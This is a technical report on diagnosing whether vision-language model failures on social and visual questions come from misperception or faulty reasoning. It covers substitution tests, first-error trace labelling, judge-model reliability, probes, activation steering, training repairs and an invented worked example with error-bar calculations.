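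Speech is another part of a scene that evaluators can supply as text. *PsycheMME* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 questions about social videos. The model scored 64.0% with the question alone, 67.0% with a transcript, 73.4% with frames and 76.5% with both. The transcript added 3.0 points, the frames 9.4 and both together 12.5, so the two gains were nearly additive. These figures measure how much each input contributed but don't show whether the model misread it, since a frame can add useful information even if the model misreads the face in it.

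Visual input can also make a model perform worse. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), models had to communicate through body language in simulated games, and one InternVL model's signals improved when the visual input was removed. So if a model does better when text replaces a video, the improvement may come from the better description or from the removal of the video. The evaluator should therefore also test the model with the text and video together.

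### Putting a glance or a tone into words

*CoMMET* (2026) notes that MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM mainly test beliefs and intentions in household settings. Their scenes depend on actions like opening a cabinet, which are easy to describe. A glance is harder to describe. "She looks at him" leaves out how long she looked, whether she turned her head or only her eyes, and whether she looked before or after he finished speaking. These details could distinguish a shared joke from a warning.

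A transcript loses tone in the same way. The word "fine" looks the same whether the speaker agrees or is furious. The evaluator can add that the voice was flat and came after a two-second pause. But the evaluator knows the right answer, so the choice of details may hint at it.

Interpretive words reveal even more of the answer. If the description reads "He glances nervously at the door" and the question is how he feels, the model only has to copy the answer. Its success wouldn't show that it can interpret a glance, or that misreading the glance caused its original mistake. A better description would be "He looks at the door three times in four seconds and rubs his thumb against his finger." Words like "smirks", "flinches" and "storms out" can cause the same problem.

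Before using a description, the evaluator can ask people to answer from it without seeing the clip. If they do much worse than people who watched the clip, the description leaves out something important. If they do well, the evaluator can remove each doubtful word and ask a new group. If removing "nervously" changes most of the answers, that word was supplying the conclusion. The answer options also need checking. While building EgoToM, Li and colleagues found that the wrong options GPT-4-Turbo wrote had more adverbs than the human narrations, so they had to simplify those options.

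We think the test works best with two descriptions that differ only in the decisive cue. For the office clip, both would mention the box, the shelf and the man's outstretched arm. One would add the smile the model reported, and the other would add the woman's actual wince. The descriptions have the same format and nearly the same length, and both draw attention to her face, so none of these can explain a change in the answer. If the model says "congratulating" with the smile and "helping" with the wince, it can draw the right inference once it has the right cue. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, correcting its perception of her face wouldn't be enough.

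## Finding the first error in the model's written reasoning

To write two descriptions like these, the evaluator needs to know which cue the model got wrong. If the model writes a reasoning trace, the trace may show it. Wang and colleagues labelled their puzzle failures by the earliest mistake in the model's reasoning, and *PerceptionComp* applies a similar rule to video. This first-error rule classifies a failure by the earliest error that matters to the answer.

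The evaluator first splits the written reasoning into claims that can each be true or false. "She smiles because the box is up" contains one claim about her face, one about the box and one about why she smiles. A claim is an observation if a careful viewer could point to it in the frames, and an inference otherwise. The evaluator checks observations against only the frames the model received, because a model isn't wrong to report a calm face if those frames left out a wince. The evaluator then checks whether each inference follows from the earlier claims, even if some of those are false.

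Here is an invented trace for the office clip. The man's shirt is green, and the right answer is that he wants to help because she has hurt herself.

| | Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The woman lifts a box onto a shelf | Observation | Correct |
| 2 | The man's shirt is blue | Observation | Wrong, but no later claim uses it |
| 3 | The woman smiles | Observation | Wrong, because she winces |
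| 4 | People reach for a colleague's shoulder only to congratulate them or to calm them down | Inference | Wrong, because it leaves out helping |
| 5 | She is smiling, so she doesn't need calming down | Inference | Follows from claim 3 |
| 6 | He is congratulating her | Inference | Follows from claims 4 and 5 |

Under the rule, labellers skip the shirt and label the failure a perception error because of the smile. Claim 6 is false, but it follows from the earlier claims, so it isn't a new error. Labellers need to be told this, or they will blame the model's reasoning for every consequence of a misreading.

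The label is still incomplete because this is a mixed error, and the model needs both corrections. If the evaluator corrects only the smile, claim 4 leaves the model with two motives, and it will probably answer that he is calming her down. If they correct only claim 4, the smile still points to congratulation. An error matters if a later step towards the answer relies on it, even when, as here, correcting that error alone would not fix the answer.

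### Why the rule favours perception

Models usually describe a scene before they interpret it, so when a trace contains both kinds of error, the misreading tends to come first. Suppose that 40 of 100 traces contain a misreading and 40 contain a faulty inference, including 16 traces that contain both, with the misreading first. If every such error leads to a wrong answer, 64 traces fail. The first-error rule labels 40 of them perception errors and 24 reasoning errors, although the two kinds of error were equally common.

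With *p* for the rate of misreadings and *r* for the rate of faulty inferences, and assuming that the two are independent, the share labelled as perception is

$$\frac{p}{p + r - pr}$$

At 40% each, this gives 63%, and at 80% each, it gives 83%. The bias is therefore greatest on the hardest benchmarks, where most traces contain both kinds of error.

Ma and colleagues found that models also invent cues while they speculate, so a reasoning error can lead to a perception error. If a faulty assumption comes before the invented cue, the first-error rule may classify the failure as a reasoning error.

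A missed cue, such as a person's wince, is harder to place than a false claim because it has no position in the trace. The evaluator should list the decisive cues before reading any traces, then record a missing cue at the first inference that needed it. "Not mentioned" is a safer label than "not perceived" because the model may have perceived the cue without mentioning it. Asking the model about the cue separately can help show whether it did.

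*PerceptionComp* avoids part of this problem by comparing each trace with an expert's. Its questions have to be solved in steps, and the point of failure is the first step where the model's conclusion differs from the expert's. For Google's Gemini 3 models, 5% of failures began at the first step, 20% at the second, 40% at the third, 25% at the fourth and the rest later. Few questions have more than four steps, and only the first failure in a trace counts, so the peak doesn't mean that third steps are the hardest.

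The first error can leave out much of what went wrong, as a published failure from the same benchmark shows. To find out what a certain person was holding, the model had to work out which of two chair styles was more common, then use the chairs to identify a kind of bag labeled "Type C" in the question. The trace describes the two styles as equally common or impossible to count, and labels these steps unsolvable. The model then takes "Type C" to mean the bag of a woman whose hoodie reads "CANADA" and correctly reports that she has a phone, but the right answer was a coffee cup held by someone else.

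The first error is about the chairs, which a viewer could count, so the rule labels the failure a perception error. But linking a type of bag to the first letter of "CANADA" is plainly bad reasoning, and a model could miscount the chairs and still reject that link.

Evaluators should therefore record every error in a trace and test the effect of correcting each one. They can cut the trace after the false claim, replace that claim with the true one and let the model continue. Because answers vary between runs, they should run the model several times from the corrected claim and the same number of times from the uncorrected one. They should then correct the errors together, which is the only way to find the mixed error in the office trace.

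Some services don't let users edit a trace. The evaluator can put the correction in the prompt instead, but telling a model about a mistake may make it reconsider everything else. The evaluator can use the blue shirt to check for this. If telling the model that the shirt is green changes its answer as often as telling it about the wince, the content of the wince correction probably isn't what helped.

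### How reliably people and models label errors

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, tested whether models can identify the kind of error in a trace. (This is Yang Shi, not the Shi of *MuMA-ToM*.) They took questions with pictures from science, mathematics and chart benchmarks, and had GPT-5 write traces with exactly one error each. There are four classes:

- In a visual perception error, the trace misreads the picture.
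- In a knowledge deployment error, it uses a wrong fact or formula, such as forgetting to halve base times height for a triangle.
- In a question comprehension error, it answers a different question.
- In a reasoning error, it makes a mistake in calculation or logic.

By the definitions used in this report, the last three are all reasoning errors.

The version published in July 2026 has 1,997 traces. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of 12 models, classified 66.65% correctly, while human experts scored between 76% and 90%. Random guessing scored 23%, but that is too low a baseline, because 44% of the traces contain a knowledge deployment error and a model that always chose that class would have beaten three of the 12.

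This report is concerned with how often a model confuses perception errors with reasoning errors, which is hard to infer from the overall score. Gemini misclassified 666 traces, and 870 traces contain either a perception error or a reasoning error in the narrow sense, so its mistakes could include almost no confusion between those two classes or a great deal. The January version includes confusion matrices, which break down a model's answers by the true class. In discussing them, Shi and colleagues say only that models didn't default to the most common class.

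Merging the three non-perception classes can only raise Gemini's accuracy, because confusing one of them with another would no longer count as a mistake. But a model that never chose perception would then score 68%. Anyone who plans to use a model for this job should measure separately how many perception errors it recognises and how many other errors it mislabels as perception.

Even a moderate error rate in the judge model's labels can distort the measured share of perception errors. Suppose 80% of failures are perception errors and the judge mislabels a third of the failures in each class. The measured share will be 60%. Mislabeling both classes at the same rate like this pulls the measured share towards one half.

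Real traces are probably harder to label than these. Shi and colleagues started with 10,000 traces and kept only those whose labels three experts approved, then removed more for poor quality. They discarded any trace whose error could plausibly belong to several classes. In a pilot with 300 traces, agreement corrected for chance was 0.80, which is high. They also report 97% agreement in the last round of checking, but that is the share of traces that passed after already passing two earlier rounds.

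Having only one error per trace also means that nobody had to decide which error came first or which one mattered. Because every trace contains an error, the benchmark can't measure how often a model would find fault with an error-free trace. When the models could answer "no error", Gemini's score fell to 61%, and the open model GLM-4.6V's fell from 50% to 29%.

### What judge models miss

A judge that labels traces also has to check observations against the picture. Khan and colleagues planted errors in good answers and found that judges often missed them when scoring one answer at a time without a reference. Depending on the judge and the prompt, 25–48% of the planted errors left the score unchanged. (The paper's figure of over 50% comes from judging generated images.) Subtle changes to objects, attributes and context, such as turning a "contemplative" man into a "bored" one, were among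 the hardest to detect.

A changed score doesn't show that the judge found the error. With the simplest prompt, planted errors changed the score 56–68% of the time, but harmless changes such as paraphrases also changed it 50–57% of the time. Much of the apparent detection may therefore be sensitivity to any change in wording.

Judges did better when they compared two answers, failing to choose the good one in 12–23% of cases. An evaluator can therefore give the judge two versions of a claim, such as "she smiles" and "she winces", and ask which one fits the frames. The judge should also be able to answer "neither", because Khan and colleagues found that judges making comparisons tended to prefer one answer even when both were equally good. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Judges sometimes named an error in their explanation without lowering the score, so it makes sense to ask for a verdict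 on each claim instead of an overall score.

Showing the judge the frames can interfere with deciding whether a claim is an observation or an inference. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, had 13 judge models label sentences containing a phrase that could be literal or figurative, and told them to decide from the sentence alone. Adding a picture of the correct reading still changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a picture of the wrong one changed 19.4%. The labels seem to have depended more on the presence of a picture than on what it showed. Deciding whether a claim is an observation or an inference usually requires only the text, so the evaluator should have the judge do that first, without the frames.

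Checking the observations requires the frames, but a judge may not use them. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this with a blind test, subtracting a judge's accuracy without the picture from its accuracy with it. It also found that judges favour informative answers over correct ones. Results improved by up to 9.8% when the judge first corrected the answers against the picture and then compared the originals with the corrected version. The same bias could lead a judge to favour a long, detailed trace, so the evaluator should include some detailed but false claims when testing a judge.

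Most of this evidence comes from planted errors. *VIABLE* (2026), which tests judges on answers meant to assist visually impaired people, found the judges unreliable at detailed diagnosis and warns that natural failures may be subtler and more entangled. A judge's accuracy on planted errors therefore probably overstates its accuracy on natural ones. It would be safer to have two people independently label a sample of real traces, checking the observations before they see the conclusion.

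### Why published shares disagree

Several teams have published the share of failures due to each kind of error. Wang and colleagues did so for puzzles, and Guo and colleagues for Humanity's Sixth Sense. The paper on PAPO, a method for training models to perceive better, attributes 67% of errors to perception. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) introduces VisReason, a set of everyday visual puzzles, and sorts the failures of one large Qwen model by kind of error. For *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025), Lu, Chu and colleagues inspected 200 hallucinations by hand.

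| Source | What the team sorted | Perception | Reasoning | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 120 failures on abstract puzzles, pictures only | 86% | 14% | None |
| PAPO | Errors on reasoning problems with pictures | 67% | At most 33% | Included in the 33% |
| Guo and colleagues | 8,573 failures on everyday and social scenes | 53% | 5% | 41% in a middle class |
| *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* | Failures on everyday visual puzzles | About 90% together with reasoning | See left | About 10%, including answers in the wrong format |
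| *PerceptionComp* | Failures on multi-step video questions | No overall share; spatial mistakes caused 60% of mid-trace failures | No overall share | Not comparable |
| Lu and colleagues | 200 hallucinations | 16% | 20% | 10% both; at least 54% neither |

The perception shares range from 16% to 86%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error for a share of 16% with 200 cases is only about five points either way.

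Part of the explanation is that the teams counted different things. Lu and colleagues sorted hallucinations, not wrong answers, and defined their classes by what happens inside the network. For them, a perception failure occurs when early layers spread attention too thinly over the picture, and a reasoning failure occurs when later layers lose track of earlier steps. These definitions assume that perception happens in early layers and reasoning in later ones. *Seeing but Not Believing* found almost the opposite pattern of attention: early layers focused mainly on text, and deeper layers attended to the relevant parts of the picture. The two papers may have studied different models, but their disagreement is a good reason not to compare the 16% with shares based on written traces.

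The other teams also drew the boundary in different places. *VisReason* classifies counting mistakes as perception errors and "hallucinated inferences" as reasoning errors. *PerceptionComp* built its questions from perceptual subtasks, so the first wrong step will usually be perceptual, whatever caused the mistake. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the share of perception errors ranges from 33%, if misidentifications and the whole middle category count as reasoning, to 82%, if missed cues and misread motion count as perception.

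The overall share of perception errors also depends on the mix of tasks. On VisReason, the Qwen model solved 1.6% of the puzzles about spotting differences between two pictures and 46.2% of those about working out a rule. With 100 puzzles of each kind, it would fail about 98 of the first and 54 of the second. Adding more of either kind would therefore change the share of perception errors, even with the same model.

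Changing the model can have as large an effect. On the VRIQ puzzles, 40% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers came after a description that passed, compared with 84% of Claude Opus 5's. The prompt also matters. When Wang and colleagues added the models' own descriptions to the same puzzles, the share of errors attributed to perception fell from 86% to 65%.

A share of errors therefore applies only to the model, questions and sorting rule that produced it. Neither the individual figures in the table nor their average can represent vision-language models in general. A team that publishes a share should also report how many failures contain both kinds of error, because sorting by the first error leaves that number out.

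### Whether the trace shows how the model got its answer

Labelling a trace assumes that the model used what it wrote, which isn't always true. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added misleading marks to pictures, most of the explanations for the resulting wrong answers never mentioned the marks, so a labeller working from those explanations would have blamed something else. Models also sometimes write errors that don't carry through to the answer, as with the puzzles that Claude Opus 5 described incorrectly but still solved.

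*Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) found that models from several major families often attended to the right evidence in the picture while giving a wrong answer. A trace might therefore omit a wince even though the network had processed that part of the woman's face. This doesn't prove that the model had recognised the wince, since more attention to the image barely improved accuracy in Tian and colleagues' training experiment.

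Sometimes the evaluator doesn't have access to the model's reasoning. Khan and colleagues could only speculate about why more reasoning made some judges worse, because they didn't have the judges' reasoning traces. A short explanation written after the answer is a poor substitute, since the model may be justifying a conclusion it already reached.

These are strong reasons not to treat a trace as a record of the computation, but an evaluator can still use it to decide what to test. If the trace includes the claims that the woman is smiling and that the man is congratulating her, the evaluator can hypothesize that the answer depends on the smile. The evaluator can then test this by correcting the claim about the smile and letting the model continue. This test works even if the original trace was unfaithful.

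Some evidence suggests that telling a strong model the type of error in a reasoning trace can help it correct the mistake. On 200 of the MMErroR questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 82.5% correctly when given the flawed trace, 84.0% when also told which step was wrong, and 90.5% when told the type of error instead of the step. Llama 4 Maverick gained much less, going from 74.0% with the trace alone to 76.5% with the error type. The errors were planted in traces written by GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show that the models' own traces are faithful.

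The correction test can't show whether a mistake arose in the image encoder or in the language model. If the answer changes, the test shows only that the model responds to the corrected text. If the answer stays the same, another error may be producing it, or the model may never have relied on the corrected claim. When the answer is still wrong after every recorded error has been corrected, the evaluator should treat the cause as undetermined, even if the trace seems to show it clearly.

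## Testing the diagnosis with internal signals and repairs

When the written reasoning leaves the cause unclear, an evaluator can run two further checks. The first is to look for the cue in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. For the clip of the woman with the heavy box, this could show whether the activations encode the wince. The second is to apply a repair aimed at the suspected stage, such as higher resolution for a perception error, and test whether it works better than a repair aimed at the other stage. Evaluators can usually read activations only in open models, because they need access to the model's internals.

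### Recognition first, then knowledge

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, combined both checks. They used questions that require a model to recognise something and then recall a fact about it, such as which country a palace is in. They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and dropped every question that any of the four could answer with a white canvas in place of the picture. That left 6,979 questions, which went through up to four steps:

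1. The model says whether the picture shows the right entity, for example Mukden Palace, and then whether it shows each of three wrong ones. It passes only with one yes and three noes, which a coin toss would produce one time in 16.
2. If the model passes, the team blurs, compresses and shrinks a copy of the picture and adds noise, in up to four levels of severity. The first copy that the model no longer recognises becomes an example of failure through image damage.
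3. The model answers the original question about the undamaged picture.
4. If it recognised the entity but answered wrongly, it gets the question again with the entity's name in it. If the name rescues the answer, the model had the fact but couldn't reach it from the picture. If not, the team treats the fact as missing.

One model placed Mukden Palace in Beijing and, when asked what the building was, said it was the Forbidden City. Another recognised a pale tussock moth but said it was native to the East Coast of North America, when it comes from Asia and Europe. The second kind of failure was more common. Missing facts accounted for 51–64% of the questions about plants and animals, depending on the model, and about 37% of those about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Inaccessible facts accounted for another 13–21%, and unrecognised entities for 6–26%.

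Under this report's definitions, the damaged pictures are cases of input loss, and an error caused by a missing fact is a reasoning error, because the model read the picture correctly. But training the model to reason more carefully won't teach it the missing fact, such as where a moth lives.

Naming the entity is a small substitution test. In the office clip, the equivalent would be adding "the woman winces" to the question when the model has recognised the wince but got the man's motive wrong.

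### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in a list of activations *h* by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{cue present}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

To look for winces, the evaluator would train the probe on clips with and without them, then test it on clips of new people. If the probe finds the wince in the image encoder's output but not in the later layers, the language model probably lost that information. If the probe fails at both stages, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

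Vo and colleagues trained probes to predict the result of each step before the model started writing its answer. A perfect probe would score 100, while a random one scores roughly the percentage of positive cases. That percentage differs from step to step, so the raw scores can be misleading. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between a random score and a perfect one the best probe closed, averaged over the four models.

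| What the probe predicts | Best source of activations | Probe | Random | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the entity | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 | 48% |
| Whether image damage caused the failure to recognise it | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 | 96% |
| Whether it answers correctly after recognising the entity | Last eight tokens of the prompt | 62.7 | 29.6 | 47% |
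| Whether the fact is missing or inaccessible | Last eight tokens of the prompt | 53.5 | 49.8 | 7% |

Activations at the image token were poor predictors of whether the answer would be right, scoring only 36.0. That makes sense if the image comes before the question in the prompt, as it usually does, because those activations can't yet reflect the question.

The probe could have scored 97.0 by detecting blur, because every damaged picture had visible blur and noise, while the pictures of unknown entities were clean. The damaged pictures also count as unrecognised in the first row, so the same shortcut may have raised that score. When the team trained the recognition probe on celebrities and landmarks and tested it on plants and animals, it scored 74.7, about what a random probe scored on the mixed set.

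The probes could barely tell missing facts from inaccessible ones, and four of the six kinds scored below the random baseline. The baseline is puzzling, because a value near 50 implies that the two classes were equally common, while in the published results missing facts were far more frequent. The safest reading is that evaluators can't yet use these activations to separate the two.

### Do the repairs match the diagnosis?

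Vo and colleagues then used the probes to choose a repair for each question. GPT-5 generated a clearer version of damaged pictures, named and described unrecognised entities, supplied one to three relevant facts when facts were missing, and only put the entity's name into the question when facts were inaccessible. The tested model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points for every model on both sets of questions. Gemma 3, for example, rose from 10.1% to 46.6% on plants and animals.

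Much of this gain comes from GPT-5's own ability, since it is a far stronger model and a fact it supplies, such as where a moth lives, may itself be the answer. In most cases, the largest share of the improvement came from the questions for which GPT-5 supplied facts. The repair for inaccessible facts is less affected by this problem, because the tested model provided the name and GPT-5 was instructed to add nothing else.

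The experiment also lacks a mismatched control. Vo and colleagues don't report results for giving facts to a model that failed to recognise the entity, or for giving the same help on every question. The probes barely distinguished missing facts from inaccessible ones, yet the gains were large, so receiving help may have mattered more than matching it to the diagnosed error.

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison in November, in *See, Think, Use*. Their repair for perception gives the model at least four times as many visual tokens. Their repair for reasoning has the model write out its steps five times and takes a vote among the answers. Neither repair uses a stronger model. To test perception, they asked the model to draw a box around the relevant object. To test reasoning, they replaced the picture with a correct text version and asked for a direct answer.

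The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly on V\*, a test about small objects in large photographs, and on geometry problems from MathVerse. The rows for questions that passed are calculated from the published percentages.

| Questions | Number | No repair | More visual tokens | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*, failed the perception test | 143 | 49.0 | 77.6 | 48.3 |
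| V\*, passed the perception test | 48 | 89.6 | 97.9 | 87.5 |
| MathVerse, failed the reasoning test | 220 | 32.3 | 34.1 | 68.2 |
| MathVerse, passed the reasoning test | 216 | 76.4 | 78.7 | 76.9 |

These results are the best evidence in this section that a diagnosis can be used to pick the right repair. Written reasoning produced a net gain of 79 correct answers on the geometry problems that had failed the reasoning test, but only one on those that had passed, even though 51 of the problems that had passed were still wrong. The contrast on V\* is weaker evidence because the model already answered nearly all the questions in the second row correctly. With InternVL3.5-8B, written reasoning gained 15 points on the geometry problems that failed the reasoning test and about four on the rest.

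A repair aimed at the wrong kind of error can also lower accuracy. Another dataset contains photographs with an object edited out. In cases where Qwen had failed the perception test on these photographs, having it write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy from 46.9% to 37.9%. In that reasoning, Qwen often concluded that the missing object was present, for instance inferring a horse from a mounted police officer.

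The tests have weaknesses. InternVL drew an acceptable box on only one of the 191 V\* questions but answered 53% of them correctly, so for that model the perception test mostly measured skill at drawing boxes. Ding and colleagues also used the answer key to decide which questions the models got wrong, which a deployed system can't do. None of their tasks involve judging people.

### Cues that the model detects but doesn't use

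Some failures improved little with either repair. One dataset tests counting with edited pictures of familiar things, such as a pig with an extra leg. Qwen often drew the right number of boxes, one around each leg, but still gave the usual number. Ding and colleagues call this "seen, not used". It accounted for 26.5% of Qwen's answers on this dataset but under 3% on V\* and on the photographs with missing objects, so it seems to arise mainly when a picture contradicts a strong expectation.

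The measurement compares an edited picture with its original. Qwen's answer changed in only 10.9% of the pairs where the number of its boxes changed. This comparison doesn't need an answer key, and because the question is the same both times, a language prior alone can't produce a change in the answer.

Qwen apparently used the picture to recognise the animal rather than to count its legs. It gave the usual number of legs for 76% of the edited pictures, but for only 17% of the same questions without a picture. A blind test would have missed this problem. Replacing the picture with a plain grey one changed 95% of Qwen's answers to these questions, which shows that the model depended on the picture but not what it used the picture for.

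Putting the model's own bounding boxes into the prompt before the question raised the rate at which its answers changed with the boxes from 10.9% to 60.9%. With more visual tokens, Qwen's accuracy on the edited pictures rose from 8.1% to 29.8%. InternVL's accuracy fell from 10.5% to 7.2% because its boxes were usually wrong. The repair did the most damage where Qwen had drawn a box around an object that was no longer there, reducing its accuracy on those questions from 46.7% to zero.

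Ding and colleagues also cite two studies with evidence from inside models. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) blurred the part of the picture that a question was about. A probe on the image encoder detected the blur, but the answer rarely changed. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that the visual evidence can remain readable inside a model that answers from expectation.

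Whether these failures are perception errors or reasoning errors depends on what the model can report. If the model, when asked about the woman's face, reports that she winces but still concludes from a learned association that her colleague is congratulating her, it has made a reasoning error. If the model describes her as smiling and only a probe can find the wince, we would call it a perception error because the model's description of the clip is wrong, although a better image encoder may not help. The pig example does not fit this distinction well. The answer "four legs" misdescribes something visible, so it counts as a perception error, yet the boxes show that the model had located all five legs.

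### Steering the activations

Researchers can also change the activations directly. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu and colleagues do this with VisionToM, which adds two corrections to the parts of the network that respond most strongly to them. They tested it on EgoToM's video questions.

For the visual correction, the team altered each video slightly to make the model answer wrongly, then averaged the difference in activations between the clean and altered videos. For the reasoning correction, they kept the video fixed and trained small networks to shift activations associated with wrong answers towards those associated with right ones. They used 30% of the questions to work out the corrections and the rest to test them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for LLaVA-Next-Video, an open model with seven billion parameters.

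| Correction | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 38.9 | 24.0 |
| Visual only | 73.2 | 39.2 | 25.3 |
| Reasoning only | 72.6 | 45.3 | 29.0 |
| Both | 74.5 | 45.3 | 29.7 |
| Random | 62.1 | 39.2 | 25.4 |
| Both, reversed | 50.6 | 20.6 | 10.1 |

On questions about beliefs and next actions, the visual correction did no better than a random one, while the reasoning correction raised scores by five or six points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed much the same pattern. This suggests that inference limits these models more than perception does on such questions. However, people scored about 72% on beliefs, so most of the gap between the models and people remained after the reasoning correction.

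On goals, each correction alone added 11 or 12 points, but together they added only 13. The interaction is 74.5 − 73.2 − 72.6 + 61.5, or about −10 points, so the two corrections mostly fixed the same answers. The goal results therefore can't be credited to one stage.

The labels "visual" and "reasoning" are also imprecise. The altered videos were designed to make the right answer less likely, so the visual correction may contain information about right and wrong answers as well as about the picture. The reasoning correction may reflect how EgoToM's right answers are usually worded. Still, the tests with random and reversed corrections show that the direction of the change matters, which many repair studies do not check.

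### Training as a repair

Training aimed at either perception or reasoning works like a repair on a larger scale, but a higher final score is weak evidence about which stage improved, because practice on similar questions can also raise scores. After perception training, an evaluator should check whether perception errors fell and whether the same amount of reasoning training would have worked as well.

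Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, introduced PAPO, the method whose paper attributes 67% of errors to perception. (This is Zhenhailong Wang.) Ordinary training of this kind rewards correct answers. PAPO adds a reward that grows with the difference between how likely the model finds its response with the full picture and with about 60% of the picture blacked out:

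$$r = \frac{p(\text{response} \mid \text{question, picture})}{p(\text{response} \mid \text{question, masked picture})}$$

This rewards responses that depend on the picture, whether or not they describe it correctly. If the reward has too much weight, training collapses and the model starts writing irrelevant text.

Wang and colleagues report relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5% over ordinary training. The largest gain is over a model whose training had collapsed. Compared with a stabilised version of that model, average accuracy was 63.2% rather than 62.3%.

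A manual count found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO than with ordinary training. Of 60 questions that the ordinarily trained model had misread, PAPO answered 41% correctly, still misread 24% and made some other error on 25%. The 25% probably includes mixed errors. The published figures add up to only 90%.

However, the final scores rose less than a large repair would produce. If PAPO had corrected 41% of the perception errors and caused no new failures, total failures would have fallen by about 27%. On the four benchmarks that supplied the errors, the three-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 44.8% to 46.0%, so failures fell by only about 2%. New failures must have offset most of the corrections. Some of the 60 questions may also have come out right by chance on a second try. Retesting the ordinarily trained model would show how often that happens.

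Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, trained perception and reasoning in separate stages. They used a substitution test to choose the data for the perception stage, keeping only questions that models got wrong from the picture and right from a caption. Two reasoning stages followed, one with text alone and one with pictures. All three stages rewarded correct answers in the required format.

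A judge model found perception errors in 857 of 3,044 answers from the original Qwen3-VL-8B, 805 after training on all the data mixed together, and 781 after training in stages. From the original model to the staged one, perception errors fell by 9%, while average accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 45.2% to 51.1%. Staged training led to only 24 fewer answers with perception errors than mixed training, a difference that could easily be chance, especially as the judge agreed with people on just 33 of 40 cases. The order of training may also not be the cause, because the mixed training apparently kept the image encoder frozen while the staged training updated it.

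The same paper contains something close to a mismatched control. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two reasoning stages alone raised accuracy by about 10 points on a visual subset of MathVerse and six on WeMath, another mathematics benchmark. Adding the perception stage brought the gains to about 11 and seven. That extra point is small if perception is the main obstacle, as Wu and colleagues argue. They attributed 86.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers in visual mathematics to perception. But the perception stage had only 90 of the 930 training steps, so the comparison was uneven. Perception training also didn't always help perception. When the team reversed the order and put the perception stage last, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 74.2% on perception benchmarks, down from 76.3% before any of this training.

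*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* gives the model a perception reward when a text-only reasoner can answer the question from the model's description. If the model's own answer is wrong but the description was good enough, training largely spares the description and penalises the reasoning. If the description was also inadequate, training penalises the description more. Removing the perception reward lowered scores on three perception benchmarks by four to seven points and changed scores on three reasoning benchmarks by 0.6 points or less.

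That effect is clear and targeted, but the evidence for it is benchmark scores rather than a count of misread cues. It also doesn't support the idea that better perception generally improves reasoning scores. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning benchmarks don't require much perception. That is hard to reconcile with the large share of errors that PAPO and *From Seeing to Thinking* attribute to perception in visual mathematics.

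For social questions, this reward might teach the model to include its conclusions in its descriptions, since a description such as "he reaches out to comfort her" would easily earn the reward. People agreed with the text-only reasoner's verdicts in 86.3% of 979 cases, but they judged only whether a description was sufficient to reach the answer, not whether it was limited to what was visible.

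## A calculated example: 400 clips and one model

We invented the 400 clips, the model and the results in this example to show how the tests fit together and how much a diagnosis can change during testing.

Each clip shows two people and has one decisive cue, like the wince in the office clip. The model answers a cue question and a social question about each clip, in separate conversations and in its own words. A judge model grades the cue answers, and people grade the conclusions. The evaluator has already excluded the clips whose questions the model could answer without the picture.

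| | Conclusion right | Conclusion wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue right | 220 | 60 | 280 |
| Cue wrong | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 400 |

The model reaches the right conclusion in 260 of the 400 clips (65%) and reads the cue correctly in 280 (70%). It gets 220 of 280 conclusions right (78.6%) when it reads the cue correctly, and 40 of 120 (33.3%) when it doesn't. The propagation gap is 45.2 percentage points, calculated from the unrounded rates.

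These counts don't show what caused the 140 failures, because hard clips can inflate the gap. An evaluator who stopped here would probably blame perception for 80 of the failures, or 57%, and reasoning for the other 60.

### Adding the verified cues

The evaluator now asks all 400 social questions again, adding to each a sentence that states the true cue, such as "Her eyes shut and her lips draw back for half a second."

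| First run | Clips | Right with the verified cue | Wrong with the verified cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue wrong, conclusion wrong | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Cue right, conclusion wrong | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Conclusion right | 260 | 248 | 12 |
| All clips | 400 | 304 | 96 |

Accuracy rises from 65% to 76%. For the uncertainty of a gain like this, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the change on each question instead of comparing two averages. Here 56 answers improve, 12 get worse and 332 stay the same. With *b* for corrected answers, *c* for spoiled ones and *n* for the number of clips, the standard error is

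$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{400}\sqrt{68 - \frac{44^2}{400}} \approx 0.020$$

The gain is 11 points, with a 95% interval of 7.1 to 14.9 (1.96 standard errors either side). If the evaluator had treated the two runs as tests on different clips, the interval would be 4.7 to 17.3. McNemar's statistic is 28.5, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that a variant called the mid-p test performs well for subsets where only a few answers change.

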